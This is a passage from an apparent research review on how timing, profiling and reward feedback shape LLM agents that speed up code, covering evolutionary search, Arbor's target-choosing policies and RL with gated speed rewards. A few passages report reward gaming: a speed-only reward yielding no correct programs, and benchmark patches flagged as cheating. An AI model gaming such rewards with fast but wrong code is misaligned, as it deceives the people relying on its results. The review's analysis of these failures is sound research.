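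This kind of reversal seems to be common. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search strategies on five optimisation tasks, varying the number of independent starts and the number of steps after each. The best way to divide a fixed budget between starts and steps depended on the task, the strategy and the size of the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single start was best with forty. An experiment with the five versions above would therefore need several budgets, because a result at one might not hold at another.

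### Scores other than running time

Several other experiments compare a search that uses scores to guide what it tries next with one that uses them only to pick the best result. Most of them use evolutionary search, in which the harness keeps a pool of earlier programs, picks one as the "parent", asks a language model to modify it, and scores the result. The scores measure the quality of a program's output rather than its speed, but there is the same problem of separating the effect of guiding the search from the effect of picking the winner.

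Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among competing services. (O-RAN is a set of open standards for the radio part of such networks.) A simulator scored each program on whether the services met their targets and how much capacity was left for other traffic. The researchers compared two methods, each with 64 proposals per run and ten runs:

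- **Prompting alone:** the model wrote 64 programs from the same prompt, and the harness kept the best.
- **Evolution from scratch:** the model wrote 16 programs from that prompt, followed by 48 revisions. For each revision the harness picked one of the four best programs so far and gave the model its code, its score and some diagnostics, such as how often each service had met its target.

The researchers then tested the winners on new simulated signal conditions, using a scale where a simple fixed rule scores 0% and a controller that always knows the true state of the radio channel scores 100%. Prompting alone averaged 16.3% and evolution averaged 32.1%. Runs varied widely, and the difference is only about twice its standard error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A rule written by hand scored 58.9%.

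This comparison between independent attempts and a search with feedback is fair because both used the same number of proposals. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because the model also saw the parent's code and the diagnostics, and either could have caused the improvement. When the researchers added the simple fixed rule to the starting pool in a further experiment, evolution averaged 51.0%. The rule itself scores 0% by definition, but its code contains a formula relating signal quality to capacity that the prompt leaves out. Useful code in a parent can evidently make a large difference even when the parent scores poorly.

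Keeping the best of many attempts helps only if the agent sometimes writes a good one. In an earlier experiment with only two services, two language models wrote 144 programs directly from the prompt, and none beat the best fixed division of capacity. Evolution found a program that did.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an evolutionary system and tests it on fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. One version always modified the initial program and received no feedback, so only selection could help, and it improved the least. A version that always modified the best program so far improved quickly and then levelled off. The full system did best by also modifying programs that it had rarely chosen before. The paper shows these results as curves, without final scores. As in the O-RAN experiment, the version without feedback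 also could not build on earlier programs.

In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Zhan Shi (2026) ran 1,750 searches, independently varying which program the model edited (the original or the best so far) and what it learned about that program's performance. The least informative setting hid the score and all the test results. Others showed the score with four failed examples, or a summary of every failure. The tasks were to improve prompts and small Python programs, and the score was accuracy, from 0 to 1. Each run allowed at most 8 evaluations for prompts and 12 for programs.

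Editing the best version so far, instead of returning to the original each time, raised accuracy by 0.238 on average. The information about failures mattered less. A model that edited the best version and saw only four failures scored 0.157 higher than one that always returned to the original but saw a summary of every failure.

Much of the benefit in the O-RAN and ShinkaEvolve experiments may therefore come from building on good programs, and less from showing the model the scores. Building on the best program so far still redirects the search, but the model may not need to see any numbers.

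It's less clear how well this result carries over to speed. In most of Yang and Zhan Shi's tasks, the starting prompt or program leaves out rules that the model can discover only from its failures, such as the exact names of the categories it should use. The researchers note that this favours methods that collect rules over several rounds. The model can't learn such rules from a running time. They also never show the model a false score, so their experiment has no equivalent of shuffled timings.

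### A verdict or a number?

If an agent does respond to measurements, it might only need to know whether its last change helped. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested this in a small pilot on a task unrelated to program speed. An agent edited a website's signup pages to get more signups from simulated users. After each edit, the harness kept the new version if signups had risen and otherwise restored the old one. In one condition, the agent then learned the number of signups and how much it had changed. In the other, it learned only whether the harness had accepted the edit.

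The site started with an average of 33.3 signups. After six edits it averaged 113.0 when the agent saw full numbers and 110.0 when it saw only verdicts. The runs overlapped (130, 117 and 92 with numbers, against 122, 104 and 104 without). A similar share of edits failed to raise signups, 0.56 with numbers and 0.50 without. With three runs of each kind, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, and Park and Choi don't claim that the numbers make no difference.

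The verdicts in this pilot tell the agent whether its edit improved the result, so unlike a checker's verdicts on correctness, they are already a form of performance feedback. For a program, the equivalent would be learning that the new version is faster, but not by how much. The pilot therefore suggests that the exact number may add little to such a verdict, not that an agent can do as well without any performance feedback.

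Another version of the pilot comes closer to removing it. The harness accepted every edit, and the agent got back only its own claims that each edit was an improvement. The share of useless edits was 0.56, the same as with full numbers. The final version of the site averaged 76.7 signups, but the best version in each run averaged 95.0, so picking the best version afterwards would have recovered about half of the gap to 113.0. The rest of the gap may come from undoing bad edits before the agent could build on them, although three runs are too few to be confident.

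Written feedback seems to matter more than the exact score. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) describes a system in which one language model judges another's work and suggests changes. When the researchers passed on only the judge's score, the result on a benchmark of plotting tasks fell from 59.85 to 54.30. But the suggestions go beyond measurement by including the judge's ideas about what to do next, and the score is also a language model's opinion.

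*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) covers programs with many interacting parts. Its system tells the model which part's changes affected which metrics. On ten of twelve datasets, it matched the final search score of AdaEvolve, another evolutionary system, after a median of 31 of the 100 iterations. In an ablation, the extra metrics and the information about which part was responsible both helped. For program speed, the closest equivalent would be a profile showing where the time goes, because an agent that sees only the total running time can learn that a program is slow but not what to change.

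*EvoAlloc* (2026) reports an experiment that withheld results from a different part of the system, the policy that allocates evaluations among candidates, but kept the candidates in the search. On the problem of packing circles into a square, the sum of the radii was 2.547 with this feedback, 2.446 without it, and 2.404 when half of the candidates were discarded at random. The policy seems to benefit from feedback on its earlier decisions, but the version without feedback varied by ±0.110, which is more than the 0.101 difference between the two.

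### What the records of searches show

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents did when they had feedback, using complete records of 121 evolutionary searches of 100 iterations each. The searches covered four systems and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The final program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, so most iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

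The researchers took 36 points at which a search had found its best program so far and reran the prompt from each one ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 0.76 of the original score. So the prompt, including the history it contained, made a good program likely without determining which one. Some drop in score is expected because the researchers chose these programs for setting records, which usually takes some luck.

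This doesn't show what the scores in the prompt contributed. One could test that directly, without repeating a whole search, by running the same saved prompts with the scores removed or shuffled and seeing whether the model proposes different programs. The paper's EvoReplay software can already run a saved step with a different context, but the replays in the paper use the original context.

Two other findings suggest that these systems make poor use of their history. About 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted in the same chain of edits, typically five iterations before. This share grew during the search in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this repetition may be sensible, since undoing a bad change also restores deleted lines.

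The other finding comes from the mathematical tasks. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a search and tuned only their numerical constants, using Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each new setting based on the results of earlier ones. With 24 evaluations per program, this matched or beat the search's final result in 13 of 15 cases. Bayesian optimisation also depends on scores, so the result doesn't count against feedback, but it suggests that language models spend many iterations on tuning that a simpler method can do more efficiently. The paper also cites work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

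*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest record for running time itself. The benchmark has 32 tasks, most adapted from scientific applications, in which an agent must make a working program faster. Tests check the results, so acceptance is weaker evidence of correctness here than in ComPilot. The paper analyses 480 runs, in which five agents attempted each task three times and decided for themselves whether to measure anything.

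| Measurements the agent made | Runs | Correct and at least 1.25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None detected | 61 | 11.5% |
| Timing only | 251 | 37.1% |
| Profiling | 168 | 44.6% |

Agents that timed their programs succeeded more than three times as often as those that didn't, but this doesn't show that timing caused the difference, because nobody assigned the agents to these groups. A better model may be more likely both to time its programs and to find a good optimisation, and some tasks may make both easier. An agent that never gets its program to build has nothing to time, so its failure would lower the success rate of the group that didn't time.

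Liu and colleagues adjusted for the task and the model when comparing the benchmark's reward, which is the share of the original running time that a correct program saves. Runs with timing scored 4.4 percentage points higher than runs without any measurement (95% interval −4.0 to 12.8), so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit and with none. The adjustment can't remove differences between runs of the same model on the same task, where an agent that is making progress has more reason to time its program. The comparison may also understate the effect, because the benchmark's public test reports running times, which agents in some of the runs without measurement may have seen.

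More measurement didn't guarantee success. Hy3 spent the largest share of its late steps on testing, but it reached a speedup of 1.25 in only 16 of its 96 runs, the fewest of the five agents.

In 31 runs, the agent produced at least two correct versions with comparable timings. Of the 70 steps from one correct version to the next, 36 made the program faster. That is about half, as we would expect if each version were an independent draw. But in 19 of the 31 runs, the last version was more than 5% faster than the first, which is slightly more often than independent draws would produce. Most versions were timed only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

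The evidence that agents use feedback to choose among existing versions is stronger. In 206 of the 480 runs, the agent restored or selected an earlier version, and in 93% of the steps where this happened, it referred to earlier feedback. If the agent then continues from the restored version, that choice also affects what it writes next.

Timings can also lead an agent to discard a good idea. Liu and colleagues examined the separate effects of one agent's changes to a program that simulates quantum circuits. One change delayed loading some large libraries until they were needed. On its own, it made the program only 1.01 times as fast, because the program still had to load them. A second change let the program use a faster method that didn't need the libraries, and with that in place, delaying them made the program about 6.4 times as fast. An agent that discarded the first change after timing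 it alone would have lost most of that gain.

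## Should the agent or a fixed rule decide what to try next?

An agent that spends an hour on a difficult change and ends up with a slower program could try the same change again or move to an easier part of the program. The timing alone doesn't show which is better. The language model often makes this choice, but a harness can also make it by a fixed rule. *Arbor* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same model, tools, hardware and measurements.

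### How Arbor keeps track of a search

Arbor speeds up whole systems instead of single programs. In the main experiment, the system was a server running the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four AMD graphics processors (GPUs). Its speed depends on its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU) and on how it schedules requests and manages memory. The benchmark replays traffic from real coding-agent sessions. A full run takes up to an hour, so Arbor can't try everything.

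Before changing any code, the agent profiles the server and builds a tree of things to optimise. Here the tree started with 5 categories and 17 specific targets. The agent also estimates how much of the possible improvement lies in each category (30% for sparse attention). For each target, the tree records whether the agent has tried it, whether the change was kept and how it affected throughput. The agent can add new targets at any time.

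A separate ledger records what the agent has learned. It contains measured facts, untested assumptions with the experiment that would disprove each one with the least effort, open questions, and dead ends with the conditions for trying them again. In one session, the agent noticed that the server never used a fast routine for low-precision numbers, because a table had no entries for the model's matrix sizes. Three targets depended on whether the agent could add the entries. Resolving that question produced the session's largest gain, 17.3%.

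After each code change, Arbor's harness restarts the server, runs the benchmark and checks correctness. It adds changes that pass to the baseline and reverts those that fail. Arbor tests the whole server each time because a kernel that is faster on its own can slow the whole system. The agent can also use an iteration only to investigate, with no penalty for producing no speedup.

### Four policies for choosing a target

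Prakriya and colleagues compared four policies:

- The sweep works through the categories in the order that the initial profile suggests, and finishes one before starting the next. Each successful change adds follow-up targets in the same category.
- The bandit ranks the categories again after every result. Its name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler has to choose which machine to play while still learning how well each one pays.
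- The swarm sends several agents to different targets at once, with separate files for each, and then tests their combined changes.
- In the last policy, the agent chooses its own targets, using the same tree and ledger.

The bandit gives each category c a score and picks the highest:

**score(c) = v × r + C × √(ln N / n)**

Here v is the category's estimated value, r is the share of attempts in it that survived, n is the number of attempts in it, and N is the number of iterations so far. The first term is larger for categories that look valuable and have produced successes. The second is larger for categories with few attempts, and the constant C, which Arbor sets to 1.41, controls its weight.

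For example, suppose that after six iterations the agent has failed four times in a valuable category and succeeded once in two attempts in a less valuable one:

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value (v) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Successes | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| v × r | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1.41 × √(ln 6 / n) | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| Score | 0.94 | 1.38 |

The bandit picks B. With C set to zero it would still pick B, with a score of 0.05 against 0. Prakriya and colleagues found something similar in a real search, where the bandit left sparse attention after several failures and moved to a category with an estimated value of only 10%. In that category, the agent merged many small GPU operations into one kernel, for a gain of 19.4%. When the researchers replayed the search with values of C from 0 to 2.82, the bandit always picked the winning category at the same step. They concluded that lowering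 a category's rank after failures matters more than the value of C.

The formula makes little use of the timings. A change that adds 1% to throughput raises r exactly as much as one that adds 17%, so the bandit records only whether each change passed. The agent can see the full figures in the tree.

### What each policy achieved

Each policy had four runs of up to 12 hours, all with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent.

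| | Bandit | Sweep | Swarm | Agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in throughput | 30.1% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 14.0% |
| Gain per iteration (percentage points) | 3.07 | 2.82 | 4.08 | 0.69 |
| Gain relative to token use | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Attempts that survived | 74% | 29% | 69% | 64% |
| Categories visited (of 5) | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

All three rules did better than the agent's own choice. The bandit was also more consistent. Its four runs ended within 1.1 percentage points of each other, while gains from the agent's own choices ranged from 6.6% to 19.1%. When the researchers gave the agent more time, all four of its runs without a rule also reached 30%, but they took 16, 18, 22 and 30 hours, compared with about six for the bandit.

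The figures in the table imply that the bandit, the sweep and the agent's own choice used about the same number of tokens, and the swarm about three times as many. They also imply that the agent went through about 20 iterations when it chose for itself, compared with about 10 under the bandit, but gained much less from each.

The policies also led to different kinds of code. The bandit mostly produced small fixes to the serving software, about 400 lines in total. The sweep worked only on sparse attention, where it improved one memory operation three times in a row and ended with a version tuned to how the GPU schedules its work. The bandit made only the basic fix to that operation. The swarm combined many changes to settings and serving software. When the agent chose for itself, it wrote about 850 lines, spread over more files.

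Choosing the target doesn't determine what the agent does with it. In the second iteration of two bandit runs, the agent worked on the same fix with the same information. In one run it noticed two related problems and gained 18.6%, while in the other it fixed only one of them and gained 0.9%. Both runs still ended near 30%.

Keeping the agent on one target may matter more than picking the best target, which would help explain why the rules did better. The sweep never ranks the categories again, and in these runs it stayed in a single category, yet it achieved about three quarters of the bandit's advantage over the agent's own choice. A harness that assigned targets at random would have tested this explanation, but the experiment didn't include one.

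All four policies had access to the same speed measurements, so the experiment compares ways of using feedback and can't show what would happen without it. Arbor checks correctness with tests, not proofs. The researchers work at AMD, which makes the GPUs, and they designed both the rules and the agent-driven version that the rules outperformed. The controlled comparison covers only one server and one language model.

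### Do rules beat language models elsewhere?

*KernelBand* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for single GPU kernels. At each step, the system picks one of six kinds of change, such as splitting the data into tiles or merging operations. Unlike Arbor's bandit, KernelBand's accounts for the size of each improvement. The average speedup was 1.57 when the bandit chose the kind of change. When a language model chose, the average was 0.97, meaning the new kernels were slightly slower than the originals, and the share of tasks with a correct kernel fell from 87.8% to 68.3%.

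Random search beat all 15 agent configurations tested in *InferenceBench* (2026), where each had two hours to speed up a language-model server. The best configuration made the server 8.08 times as fast as a slow baseline. Choosing settings at random and keeping the best made it 10.20 times as fast. A standard parameter search, which uses earlier results to choose new settings, reached 11.53 times the baseline speed in two hours.

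The agents knew what to try but tested little of it. They mentioned low-precision arithmetic in 96% of runs, for example, but the median run tried only one set of non-default settings. Also, 63 of the 180 runs failed a check or left no working server, and these counted as no speedup. Counting each run's best valid server instead of its last one raises the top configuration to 9.44, still below random search. However, the search methods used a list of settings prepared by the researchers, while the agents had to find the settings themselves.

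Some evidence favors letting the agent decide. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compares coding agents with fixed-workflow systems by the quality of the solutions their algorithms find. On a scheduling problem, four coding agents had average errors between 0.45% and 1.08%, while ReEvo, a fixed workflow, had 1.94%. OpenEvolve, another fixed workflow, had an advantage on that problem but did worse than a coding agent at improving a complex solver for the travelling salesman problem. Darwin, a system described in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), replaces formulas like Arbor's with agents that steer the search.

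These results may be compatible. A fixed rule seems to work well when someone can list the options in advance and the main difficulty is testing enough of them. An agent that reads the code may do better when the useful options aren't on any list.

### A running time or a profile?

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent speeding up existing software libraries does better when it gets a profile as well as running times. The harness makes the agent continue after its first working patch. It measures the patch, returns feedback and prompts the agent for another, up to five times, then keeps the fastest correct one.

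To make a profile, the harness interrupts the program 100 times a second for ten seconds and records which functions are running. A language model then summarises the results. The profile includes compiled code, such as the C code inside Python libraries, which Python's built-in profiler can't break down by function.

The researchers ran four versions with GPT-5.1 on two benchmarks, GSO (102 tasks) and SWE-fficiency-Lite (100 tasks). Each score is the share of tasks where a correct patch achieved at least 95% of a human expert's speedup, excluding patches flagged as cheating.

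| Feedback after each patch | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 29.4% | 46% |
| Running time and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Running time and profile | 34.4% | 57% |
| All three | 39.2% | 74% |

When the agent received the profile as well as the running time, it solved 5 more tasks on GSO and 11 more on the other benchmark. The profile helped much more when the agent also received test results, perhaps because an agent with a profile tries more ambitious changes, which are easier to get wrong. Each version ran only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

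In four of the five extra tasks on GSO, the human expert had changed compiled code. One example is a text-replacement function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The agent's first two patches made it 1.40 and then 2.36 times as fast. The profile showed that the function still spent a lot of time creating an object for every piece of text, which the agent couldn't avoid with small changes. The agent then wrote a new routine in C, which raised the speedup to 5.56. The next profile showed a slow step in that routine, and removing it raised the speedup to 5.87.

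Deng and colleagues also ran another agent, OpenHands, five times on each task and picked its best patch using the benchmarks' hidden tests. This cost more than twice as much as PerfAgent but scored lower, with 26.5% against 39.2% on GSO and 68% against 74% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The researchers conclude that better feedback, not extra attempts, explains PerfAgent's results. But when PerfAgent received only running times as feedback, it scored 46% on SWE-fficiency-Lite, far below OpenHands's 68%, so running times alone didn't reliably beat starting again. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents differ and PerfAgent often used up its budget on that benchmark after one or two patches.

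Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, found a similar benefit in applications made of many small services. They slowed the applications down and scored agents on how much of the lost speed they recovered. All the agents could run a load test, and giving one of them a profiling tool as well raised its score from 39.4 to 47.7 out of 100. This was a single run, and the agent's score fell on two of the seven applications.

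Without the tool, agents often fixed something that hardly mattered. In one case, an agent dismissed five cache reads with the comment "The 5 individual gets are cheap". Each read was fast, but a lock around them made all requests wait in line, which was the main cause of a 141-fold slowdown. Of the runs that scored zero, 48.7% produced correct code that was no faster.

More detailed feedback can also make results worse. When Ran and colleagues removed the list of six changes from KernelBand and let the model write freely, it produced a correct kernel for 78.0% of tasks. Adding raw profiling data to the prompt lowered this to 43.9% and didn't improve the average speedup. In the full system, a rule uses the profile to exclude changes aimed at a part of the GPU that is already close to its limit. Removing profiling from that system reduced the speedup from 1.57 to 1.26. The model may therefore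 need the harness to interpret the profile for it.

### Recording which change did what

A profile describes one version of a program. The system in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* records what happened between versions. It compares each new program p′ with the program p it came from and stores two things:

**C = {n : p[n] ≠ p′[n]}  and  Δ = μ(p′) − μ(p)**

C lists the functions and constants whose code changed, μ stands for all the metrics, and Δ shows how much each metric changed. The language model receives the ten most recent records. If the search stalls, it also receives comparisons with the original program, which can show that a series of changes is worthwhile even if the latest one made things worse. However, when an edit changes several functions at once, the record can't show which of them helped.

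The researchers tested this on programs that rank search results. In an ablation on three datasets, the average quality score was 0.358 for the basic system, 0.382 with extra metrics, and 0.403 with the record of which parts had changed. Results varied between runs, and on one of the datasets the record lowered the average. On the task of packing circles into a square, which has only one metric, the full system scored 2.617 and the basic one 2.619. A record of changes would probably also add little to a search for faster programs if total running time were the only metric.

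The metrics also included the number of tokens each ranking program used. When the score counted only quality, the system's programs used 71,800 tokens per query, more than the basic system's 53,700. When the score included token use, this fell to about 12,700. Showing the model the token counts wasn't enough to keep them down when they didn't affect the score.

### When an agent gives up on hard targets

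Agents that choose their own targets tend to leave the difficult ones early. In Arbor, 23% of the agent's reasoning steps reversed an earlier decision when it chose its own targets, compared with 6% when a bandit algorithm chose them. The agent often abandoned its own choice of task and moved to another part of the system, whereas under the bandit it mostly changed how it carried out the assigned task.

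A rule can also give up too soon. In Arbor's formula, a single failure in a category without any successes reduces v × r to zero. The bandit therefore leaves categories readily, but only between attempts, after a measurement. In the run where the agent gained only 0.9%, it found the other half of the fix five iterations later, after it had moved on to other categories. Staying longer also has a drawback, since the sweep had to discard 71% of its attempts.

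A failed target may also become worthwhile later. One memory optimisation helped in three of Arbor's sessions but slowed the server by 3% in a fourth, because earlier changes had rearranged the data. In *Accelerate Bench*, a change that did almost nothing alone became valuable after another change. Arbor's ledger allows for this by recording the conditions under which a failed target is worth retrying.

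More time helps only if the agent keeps the improvements it has already found. Arbor's harness undid every failed change, and its agent kept improving after 12 hours. In *InferenceBench*, where agents could overwrite a working server, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a speedup of 3.37 after two hours and 3.24 after eight.

Better instructions can provide some of the same discipline while letting the agent choose its target. *InferenceBench* instructed two agents to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record every result and save the last 15 minutes for checking. Claude Opus 4.7's valid runs rose from 5 to 11 out of 12, and its average speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61. GPT-5.4 already had 10 valid runs, and its average speedup rose only from 5.08 to 5.51.

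## What changes when measured speed becomes a training reward?

Instructions and timings influence an agent only while they are in its prompt. IDS, ComPilot and Arbor never change the language model. An agent that spends hours learning that a list is faster than a tree starts the next task without that knowledge, unless the harness saves notes for it. Training instead uses the measurements to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The adjusted model then proposes different programs even on new tasks, before any program has been timed.

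Both effects fit into the formula for a search policy, with θ standing for the weights:

**P_θ(next candidate | task, history)**

Training changes the model's parameters θ, whereas feedback within a session changes only the history. After training, even the first candidate, written with an empty history, comes from a different distribution.

### Paying for speed only after the check

In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, each program receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward programs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) dates training on unit tests to CodeRL in 2022 and describes PIE, a 2024 project that taught models to write faster code from existing pairs of slow and fast programs. The experiments below, from 2025 and 2026, include speed in the reward.

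Speed can't be the whole reward, because a program that does nothing is very fast. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded only speed, the trained model produced no correct programs at all. A gated reward avoids this in three steps:

1. The harness compiles the program and runs the checker.
2. If the checker rejects the program, the reward is zero or a penalty, however fast the program is.
3. If the checker accepts it, the harness works out the speedup and calculates the reward from that.

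In *SuperCoder*, a system for speeding up assembly code (the readable form of machine code), the reward is 0 if any test fails and equals the speedup if all tests pass. Chambon and colleagues got their best results with a stricter rule, which rewards a program only if it is correct and ranks among the fastest 30% of human solutions. When they tried separate rewards for correctness and speed, so that a fast but wrong program still received some reward, 35.8% of programs were correct, compared with 46.2% under the stricter rule.

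### How GRPO favours the faster program

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several programs for the same task, and GRPO compares each reward with the average of the group:

**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

A positive advantage makes a program more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model writes four programs and all of them pass:

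| Program | Speedup | Advantage if speed is rewarded | Advantage if only correctness is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | +1.63 | 0 |

With a speed reward, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so training makes D more likely and A and B less likely. It neither reinforces nor discourages C, although C is twice as fast as the baseline, because C's reward equals the group mean. If the reward covers only correctness, all four programs get a reward of 1, which is also the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the group also included a fifth program that failed, training would make that program less likely and reinforce the other four equally, regardless of speed.

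The group also provides no training signal if every program in it fails, which happens often with strict gates. In one run by Chambon and colleagues, 40 to 50% of groups had identical rewards at the start of training.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If four copies of one program have measured speedups of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, which is more than D got for a real speedup of 4. Chambon and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but skip the division.

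### A formal checker behind the gate

*LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, CGO 2026) uses a checker that covers far more than a set of tests. Its model rewrites functions in LLVM's intermediate language, the form a program takes before LLVM turns it into machine code. The checker, Alive2, uses a solver to establish that the old and new functions behave the same. It is weakest on loops, which it follows for only a limited number of rounds, and the researchers found a couple of wrong verdicts in their test set.

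The model was Qwen2.5-3B, which is very small. Its task was to do the work of *instcombine*, the part of LLVM that replaces short sequences of instructions with cheaper ones. Training had three stages:

1. A first GRPO run served mainly to collect the model's typical mistakes, along with Alive2's explanation of each.
2. The researchers trained the model on these mistakes, explanations and corrections. They then used GRPO to reward answers that Alive2 accepted, with a bonus for matching instcombine's output exactly and partial credit for resembling it.
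3. A final GRPO run replaced this with a gated speed reward and dropped the instcombine examples.

The final reward is zero if Alive2 doesn't accept the function or if the speedup u is 1 or less. Otherwise it is

**reward = min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1))^γ**

where U is a cap and γ is greater than 1, which favours large speedups. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, a speedup of 2 earns 0.25, and a speedup of 3 or more earns 1.

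The researchers tested the model on 4,386 functions held out of training. If Alive2 didn't accept an answer, they kept the original function and counted no improvement.

| Model | Accepted by Alive2 | Unchanged copies | Functions improved | Average change in estimated running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.2% | 56.8% | 1.2% | −0.2% |
| After the correctness stage | 89.5% | 1.4% | 81% | −38.2% |
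| After the speed stage | 89.9% | 1.5% | 84% | −50.7% |

The speed stage made the functions faster without making the model less reliable. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the speed reward, because the last model had more training than the one before it, and the paper doesn't include a version that spent the same extra time on the correctness reward. The correctness stage also encouraged speed, since it rewarded the model for imitating an optimiser.

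The running times are also estimates. Fang and colleagues added up LLVM's built-in cost for each instruction instead of running the code. This removes timing noise, but the reward can only be as accurate as those costs.

By this estimate, the final model made functions 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. Its code was faster than instcombine's on 20.1% of functions and slower on 22.6%. Picking the better of the two for each function gave a 17% improvement over instcombine alone, so the model had learned some optimisations that instcombine, its teacher, lacks.

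### Correctness and speed rewards compared

The other systems accept programs on the strength of tests. Among them, Chambon and colleagues have the cleanest comparison between the two kinds of reward. Their model reads a competition problem and writes a program in a single attempt, without seeing any timings, so any difference must come from the weights. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with the same enlarged set of tests, once for correctness alone and once with the strict gate:

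| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 30% | At least one of ten attempts in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 9.3% | 28.2% |
| Correctness and speed | 46.2% | 19.1% | 42.7% |

The speed reward doubled the share of fast programs and left correctness almost unchanged. The last column also lets us compare training with picking the best of several attempts. Ten attempts by the model trained only for correctness were more likely to include a fast program (28.2%) than one attempt by the model trained for speed (19.1%). But the speed-trained model also did better than the correctness-trained model when both had ten attempts, so training did more than make the model produce its best program on the first attempt.

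The result held for two larger models. CWM 32B went from 17.1% to 30.9% on the same measure and lost about one point of correctness. Qwen 2.5 32B went from 14.2% to 24.2% but lost more than four points of correctness.

Other work has found the same tension between speed and correctness. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that stricter speed requirements in the reward produce fewer slow programs but more wrong ones on problems near the limit of the model's ability. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) found that GRPO improved speed more quickly than RLOO, a similar method, but correctness fell late in training.

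A speed reward can also raise a speed score without making correct programs any faster. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave small rewards to failed programs for getting as far as compiling or running, and larger ones to correct programs for approaching an expert's speed. On average, the trained model closed 38.6% of the gap between a simple baseline and the expert version, up from 8.1% before training. But wrong programs count as zero in this average, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. Dividing the average by that share shows that correct programs closed 73% of the gap before training and 71% after. The score improved because more programs were correct, though the trained model may have been solving harder tasks, which would hide some progress in speed.

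### SuperCoder

The same calculation gives a different result for *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a C program and the assembly code that gcc produces at its highest standard optimisation level, and asked for a faster program. They trained the model on 7,872 programs and tested it on 200 others. Before training, 61.4% of its answers passed the tests and the average speedup was 1.10. After training with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, 95.0% passed and the average speedup was 1.46. GRPO did about as well, with 94.7% and 1.44.

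These averages count a failed or slower program as a speedup of 1, since the user can keep the original. The programs that passed therefore had an average speedup of about 1.16 before training and 1.48 after. If the pass rate alone had risen, the overall average would have reached only about 1.15, so most of the gain came from faster programs.

Wei and colleagues didn't train a version on correctness alone, but they did try other ways of using the measurements. First, they took the best of eight attempts by the untrained model, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The resulting programs were about as fast as those from a single attempt by the trained model. They also trained the untrained model to imitate the best of its eight attempts on each task. Its pass rate was then 92.5% and its average speedup was 1.39, within the margin of error of the reward-trained model's 1.46. The model could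 therefore learn much of what it learned from the reward by imitating selected programs instead.

The trained model still gained from extra attempts, reaching 1.93 with the best of eight. A reward that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests lowered the single-attempt average to 1.38.

The work is also a chapter of Wei's (2026) Stanford thesis, *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*. Wei warns there that the generated assembly "lacks correctness guarantees". The only check is a set of tests, which run 96.2% of the lines in the evaluation programs.

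### CUDA-L1

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines training with feedback in the prompt. It trained a model to write fast GPU code for the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark of machine-learning operations. The model first imitated working code that other language models had written. It then trained on those of its own programs that ran and gave the right results, whatever their speed. Only the third stage rewarded speed.

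In contrastive reinforcement learning, the prompt contains two earlier programs with their speedups, and the model has to explain why one is faster before writing its own. The new program's speedup is the reward and can also appear in later prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues, who named the method, argue that ordinary training leaves the model unable to reason about speed, because the reward changes the weights but never appears in the prompt.

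| Version | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Tasks made faster (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.14 | 1.00 | 50 |
| With training on its own correct programs | 1.36 | 1.09 | 175 |
| With a speed reward as well (plain GRPO) | 2.41 | 1.33 | 207 |
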